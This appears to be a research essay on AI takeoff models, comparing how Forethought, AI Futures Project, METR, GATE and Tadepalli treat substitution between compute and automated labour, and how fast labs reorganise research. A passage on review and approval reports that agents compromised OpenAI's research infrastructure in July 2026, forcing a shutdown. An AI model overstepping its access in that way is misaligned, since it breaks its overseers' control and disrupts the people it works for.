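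These calculations assume that suitable techniques exist at every ratio of labour to compute, and that a laboratory always closes the same share of the gap in a given time. If researchers make the easy changes first, the half-life will lengthen. Growth in compute reduces the loss, because techniques only have to keep up with the ratio of labour to compute. With labour growing tenfold a year and a one-year half-life, the long-run loss is 40% if compute is fixed, but 18% if compute doubles every nine months.

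### How fast laboratories are changing now

Laboratories are already changing their mix of inputs quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced that family of models in July, the share of the company's research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Over the same period, token use by agents within the company grew about 22-fold. If labour grew at that rate, even a three-month half-life would leave output about 21% below its fully adjusted level.

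Tokens are not labour, though, and OpenAI cautioned that these adoption figures do not measure research progress. The growth is also in L, the labour in use, and does not show how far L\* has followed. It does show that a company can shift chips from experiments to automated labour without waiting for new hardware.

OpenAI can move chips between projects at least as quickly. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI found that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the decline. This is evidence of how fast a laboratory can adopt a change rather than invent one, because researchers already had other uses for the chips and were moving existing methods to different models.

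Agents are getting better at carrying out the work, but unevenly. In *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. The mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

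Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. A redesign needs several kinds of work, and unaided agents would probably get stuck on the hardest. If it consisted of ten tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish all ten without help about once in 2,400 attempts. Even at 79% per task, they would do so 9% of the time.

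Agents can already help rebuild tools. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated old scientific programs and made them run faster. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

A laboratory that updates an old program can compare the new version with the old one. When it builds software for an untried research technique, it has no earlier version to compare against and must also decide what the software should do. Updating a program also does not, by itself, reduce the number of experiments that researchers need.

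OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working without human direction, made several improvements to the software that runs OpenAI's models. These improvements save compute at any ratio of labour to chips, so they are closer to a rise in A\* than to a redesign of research for abundant labour.

A speedup in coding also produces a smaller speedup in research. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, models researchers who divide their time between coding and other work. In the model, an eightfold rise in code output makes them about 2.8 times as productive overall, and this barely changes as the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work goes from 0.5 to 2. Thomas Kwa of METR made the calculation, and not all of his colleagues accept it. It assumes that the extra code is useful, but researchers might test more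 ideas without finding many more good ones.

The broadest measurement of speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

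METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments may explain part of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more research compute, and that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, a 1.9-fold speed-up takes 3.2 times the labour if research compute is unchanged, but only 1.8 times the labour if it has doubled.

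If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic has responded to more abundant labour partly by running more experiments rather than by learning to manage with fewer. OpenAI's data look similar. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown a great deal. Companies that can still buy more chips have less reason to redesign their research, so the current pace of redesign may be a poor guide to how fast they would redesign it if they had to.

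### Review and approval

People can delay a reorganisation even when the experiments are quick. The Rundown AI reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent one minute checking each hour of that work would need 46 minutes a day. With about ten times as many agents, checking would fill the working day. A laboratory with hundreds of agents per person would have to check only a sample, or have other AI systems do most of the checking.

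OpenAI's mathematical work gives an idea of the burden. The company released a large set of results in October 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A mistake in a research technique could be harder to notice and do more damage, because it would affect every experiment that researchers chose or interpreted with that technique.

Approvals also add waiting time. Anthropic has described how Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If the engineer replies the next morning, 16 hours later, a system that thinks 30 times faster than the engineer has lost the equivalent of 20 days. Ten such approvals in a row would add about a week, which hardly matters if the half-life is three months but would double a half-life of one week.

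Companies could let AI systems approve more changes themselves, but recent incidents give them reasons not to. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service its training relied on and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Research slowed while teams adapted to the new restrictions. One safety incident can therefore disrupt research for as long as the whole reorganisation Davidson has in mind would take.

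Some delays may be deliberate. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki later proposed common limits, based partly on how well models predict text, that companies would not exceed until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures and discussing the drawbacks of such a measure. Such limits would slow new models more than new research methods, because researchers could keep testing techniques on models below the limit. A laboratory that waited six months for permission to exceed the limit could use the time to do much of the work of adapting its techniques to its supply of labour.

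## How takeoff models represent substitution that changes over time

Takeoff models are simulations in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Forecasters build them to estimate how quickly automated research would change AI. Every model needs a rule for what happens when labour multiplies but the number of chips stays the same. The leading models use very different rules, and none includes a gradual change of techniques.

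### Two forerunners

Most of the later work started from Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework. Epoch AI programmed the online version, which it presents in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The framework divides AI research into many tasks. According to AI Futures Project, the size of the research effort depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute that runs the AI workers and the compute for experiments. The framework therefore separates two uses of compute, a distinction that several later models dropped.

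Epoch AI's own model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), has a simpler rule. If S is the efficiency of AI software and I is total spending on software research, then

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × I^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ measures the returns to spending. A second factor slows growth as software nears a maximum. A dollar has the same effect whether it buys chips or pays researchers, so the equation has no elasticity of substitution between them. Epoch AI suggests lowering λ to allow for a shortage of human researchers. A lower λ could stand for a shortage of compute too, but it would be the same at every ratio of labour to chips, so it could not represent a bottleneck that tightens as labour multiplies.

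*GATE* includes a delay in adding chips. Adding them faster costs disproportionately more because factories and supply chains take time to expand. The model has no similar constraint on how quickly research methods can change.

### Models with a fixed elasticity

The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, covers the period after AI has fully automated AI research. It has three equations:

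rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^(1−α) × C^α

L = d × S

R is research effort, L is cognitive labour, C is compute for experiments, and a and d are constants. The second equation is Cobb–Douglas, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. In the third, L grows in step with software while C stays fixed. The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r = λ(1−α)/β, the number of times software doubles when cumulative cognitive effort doubles. The median r is 1.2, and the range is 0.4 to 3.6. When r is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before.

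Davidson and Houlden account for compute bottlenecks in their estimate of r. They started from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and raised it to about 4 to allow for growing capabilities and better post-training. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy improvements available at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for expected diminishing returns. In the simulations, r keeps falling as software approaches its limits, but σ stays constant.

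Forethought's earlier note on bottlenecks used a ρ of −0.2 as an example. With that value in the feedback model, and if the two inputs start out equally important, progress accelerates only until labour has grown about fivefold, and then slows down. With a ρ of −0.4, it starts to slow once labour has slightly more than doubled.

The AI Futures Model keeps a ceiling but lets one kind of cognitive labour escape it. Coding labour and experiment compute combine in a CES function to give experiment throughput:

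X = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The median ρ is about −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87. The exponents give both inputs diminishing returns even before they limit each other. A hundredfold increase in parallel coders counts as a tenfold increase in coding labour, which makes throughput 2.9 times as high if α is 0.5. With unlimited coding labour, throughput would reach a ceiling of about 87 times today's level. The modellers' 90% interval for the pace of research in that case runs from 2 to about 200 times the present pace, so the model hardly narrows the dispute over the ceiling.

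Research taste then multiplies the result:

rate of change of S = T × X × S^(1−β)

where T is the value of a typical chosen experiment. No elasticity of substitution applies to T. If coding labour is so abundant that only compute limits throughput, doubling T is worth as much as 2.9 times the experiment compute. In the model, a researcher in the top 0.1% has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and AI systems continue along the same curve past the human range. Nine standard deviations above the median would correspond to about 45 times the median researcher's taste, a figure that rests entirely on extrapolation.

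More coding labour matters less and less as experiment compute becomes scarce, so the fastest takeoffs usually depend on improvements in research taste. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

Lifland also says that a company could move to research that relies more on labour and less on experiments once it has vast amounts of labour, and that this shift "isn't modeled". AI Futures Project published his adjusted forecast alongside the simulations. He raised the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year of full coding automation from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He attributed the larger change mainly to automation of chip-making and the wider economy, which the model also omits. The shift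 to less compute-heavy research is therefore part of a small adjustment by judgement, and the published figures don't show how large a part.

METR's simpler model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, goes back to Cobb–Douglas:

rate of change of S = [L/(1−f)]^a × C^z × S^(1−β)

L is now human labour, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of tasks makes the same staff 100 times as productive. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve with the effective compute of the best AI, and never reaches 100%. The exponents a and z add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that sum is between 0.12 and 0.35. β is between 0.3 and 1. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

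Kwa sets σ to 1 for two reasons. He does not find it absurd that unlimited compute would allow unlimited progress. He also argues that σ hardly matters during the forecast, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, the ratio stays roughly constant.

The second reason holds at the lower end of his range. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.15, ten times the labour per unit of compute gives a pace 9% below the Cobb–Douglas pace. At 100 times the labour, the gap is 32%, or 61% if ρ is −0.4. Kwa's smaller weight on labour would shrink these gaps. The argument also depends on continued compute growth and on some tasks always needing people. It does not support a σ of 1 in a software intelligence explosion, where automated labour could multiply 900-fold or more on the same chips.

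### Measuring the feedback without choosing an elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues gauge the current strength of the feedback without assuming a particular production function. They multiply three local elasticities, each the percentage response of one quantity to a 1% change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

The first elasticity, the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, is about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The third, the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, is about 6.5 on a capability scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the product of the three elasticities to exceed 1, the second, the response of research effort to capabilities, must exceed 1/6.5. This means one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

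They roughly estimate the actual response at 9% per index point, compounded, because Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude and the company's models had gained 16 points on the index since coding agents appeared. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the feedback further below the threshold. But they also think the response has been rising.

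A local elasticity can change, and nobody has to specify in advance how it will. In this framework, σ determines how quickly the second elasticity falls as experiments become scarce. In the earlier example of a hundredfold increase in labour, the gain from 1% more labour falls from 0.5% to 0.14% under the old techniques, and a full redesign brings it back to 0.5%. Feedback could therefore rise above the threshold, fall below it, and later rise above it again. Today's 9% is not enough to predict these changes. Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change as an extension they might add.

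### Different quantities with the same symbol

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a task-based model with a σ of 0.61. This σ measures substitution between research tasks, such as writing code and choosing a direction, so its low value does not imply that labour is a poor substitute for compute. He took the value from *GATE*, and he reports that models of this kind generally use 0.5 to 0.67, based partly on economy-wide estimates for capital and labour. His model includes compute for running AI researchers but not for experiments.

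Human labour is therefore the bottleneck. If AI can do a share f of tasks, research effort cannot exceed L/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited compute for those tasks. If σ is 0.61 and AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times what the human staff could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times what they could do alone.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to keep needing less compute to run, so that the same chips supply more labour, and to keep learning new tasks. The measure of returns for each must exceed 1. The baseline values are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both measures exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. The elasticity between tasks (σ) accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Even if σ were zero, the capability measure would be about 1.35 at his other baseline values. But a fixed supply of experiments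 that labour could not replace would further limit progress, so the 49% is not evidence that compute bottlenecks are unimportant.

| Source | What σ links | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | Research compute and cognitive labour | 2.58, or about 0 for near-frontier experiments |
| Forethought | Experiment compute and cognitive labour | 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Experiment compute and coding labour | 0.87 |
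| AI Futures Project | Different coding tasks | 0.33 |
| METR | Compute and labour | 1 |
| METR | Different research tasks | 0 |
| Tadepalli | Different research tasks | 0.61 |

Only the rows that relate compute to labour are relevant to whether a shortage of chips would hold back research even with abundant researchers. The two rows for AI Futures Project show that the quantities can differ widely within one model.

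A modeller could adapt Tadepalli's moving ceiling to experiments by replacing the share of tasks that still need a person with the share of research questions that still need a large run. The ceiling would then rise as researchers found ways to answer more questions without large runs, even if σ stayed the same.

### Dividing chips between researchers and experiments

Automated researchers need the same chips as their experiments. Suppose a company gets 900 times the labour but has to use 20% of its experiment compute to run it. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, research speeds up 3.9 times, compared with 4.8 times if the labour needed no chips. Under Cobb–Douglas, it speeds up 27 times, compared with 30.

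The best division depends on σ. If α is 0.5 and e is the amount of labour that one unit of compute supplies, scaled to 1 at the start, research is fastest when

chips for researchers / chips for experiments = e^(σ−1)

Suppose a company starts by dividing its chips equally between running AI researchers and running experiments, and better software then cuts the compute each researcher needs by a factor of 1,000. If σ is 1, the equal division is still best. If σ is 0.71, the company should cut the researchers' share to 12% and use the rest for experiments, which gives a speed-up of 7.2 times, compared with 4.9 times under the equal division. Moving chips to experiments can at most double the experiment compute in this example, so it raises the limit on the speed-up but doesn't remove it. A company that starts with only a few percent of its chips running researchers has even less to gain from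 moving them.

None of the newer models lets a company choose how to divide compute between experiments and automated researchers. Forethought's model holds experiment compute constant and lets labour grow without drawing on it. The AI Futures Model assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and automated coders. In *GATE*, a planner divides compute optimally between training and inference, but there is no separate stock for experiments. Tadepalli leaves the allocation of compute among its uses to future research.

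### Why a static function cannot settle a question about feedback

A CES function is static, so it cannot show how one period's output changes the next period's inputs, a feedback that an explosion depends on. The table compares the growth rate of software after a thousandfold improvement with its initial rate, using Forethought's λ and β and equal weights.

| σ | Experiments stay as expensive | Experiments get cheaper as fast as researchers do |
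|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.46 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 11 times |

In the right-hand column, σ makes no difference because the ratio of labour to experiments never changes. In the left-hand column, it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. But even with a σ of 1 (Cobb–Douglas), progress slows down at the bottom of Forethought's range, where r is 0.4, because ideas get harder to find too quickly.

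With these values and σ below 1, partial savings on experiments are enough only if the compute needed for an experiment falls at least 0.42 times as fast, on a log scale, as the compute needed to run a researcher. The earlier example of small training experiments gave 0.37, slightly below this threshold. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Forethought had already reduced r to allow for fixed compute, so the same bottleneck is partly counted twice.

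### Adding techniques that change

A takeoff model can represent reorganisation with one extra variable, L\*, the amount of labour that current techniques suit. Jones's formula, with a short-run ρ of −0.4, replaces the Cobb–Douglas equation for research effort, and L\* moves towards actual labour, L, with a given half-life. Labour rises as software improves, and how fast software improves depends on how well the techniques suit the current amount of labour, so the growth of labour is not set in advance.

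The table shows how many months software takes to improve by each factor. The calculation assumes that software initially doubles every month, which is an invented figure, and that research techniques initially suit the mix of compute and researchers. The other values are Forethought's medians, but the calculation leaves out Forethought's limits on software improvement.

| Adjustment half-life | Long-run σ | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
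|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant adjustment | 1 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 months | 1 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 17.5 |
| 1 year | 1 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 25.8 |
| Instant adjustment | 0.85 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 33.0 |
| Techniques never change | – | 3.3 | 13.0 | 67.3 |

The first tenfold improvement takes nearly the same time in every row, but a millionfold improvement takes almost five times as long in the slowest case as in the fastest. Over a millionfold improvement, the long-run elasticity matters more than the delay in reaching it, since progress is slower with an instant move to techniques with a σ of 0.85 than with a move to a σ of 1 that has a one-year half-life. Over a thousandfold improvement, the instant move is faster.

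With a one-year half-life, progress slows to about two-thirds of its starting rate after 21 months, when software has improved roughly 100,000-fold, and then speeds up again as techniques catch up. A forecaster who fitted a fixed σ to the first year and a half would see the bottleneck tightening and might predict that progress would keep slowing.

In the Cobb–Douglas version with instant adjustment and no limit on software, the equations give infinite progress after 29 months. If adjustment has any positive half-life, progress stays finite at every date, because labour that grows faster than techniques can adapt soon adds almost nothing. In the long run, the growth rate can double at most about once every 1/(r−1) half-lives, which is five half-lives when r is 1.2. With a half-life of three months, that is once every 15 months.

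Like the earlier calculations, these assume that suitable techniques always exist, and also that finding them uses no scarce experiments. A sceptic could use the same variable with a lower long-run σ or a lengthening half-life. Both sides would then have to put numbers on how far techniques can adapt and how long that takes, which current models leave out.
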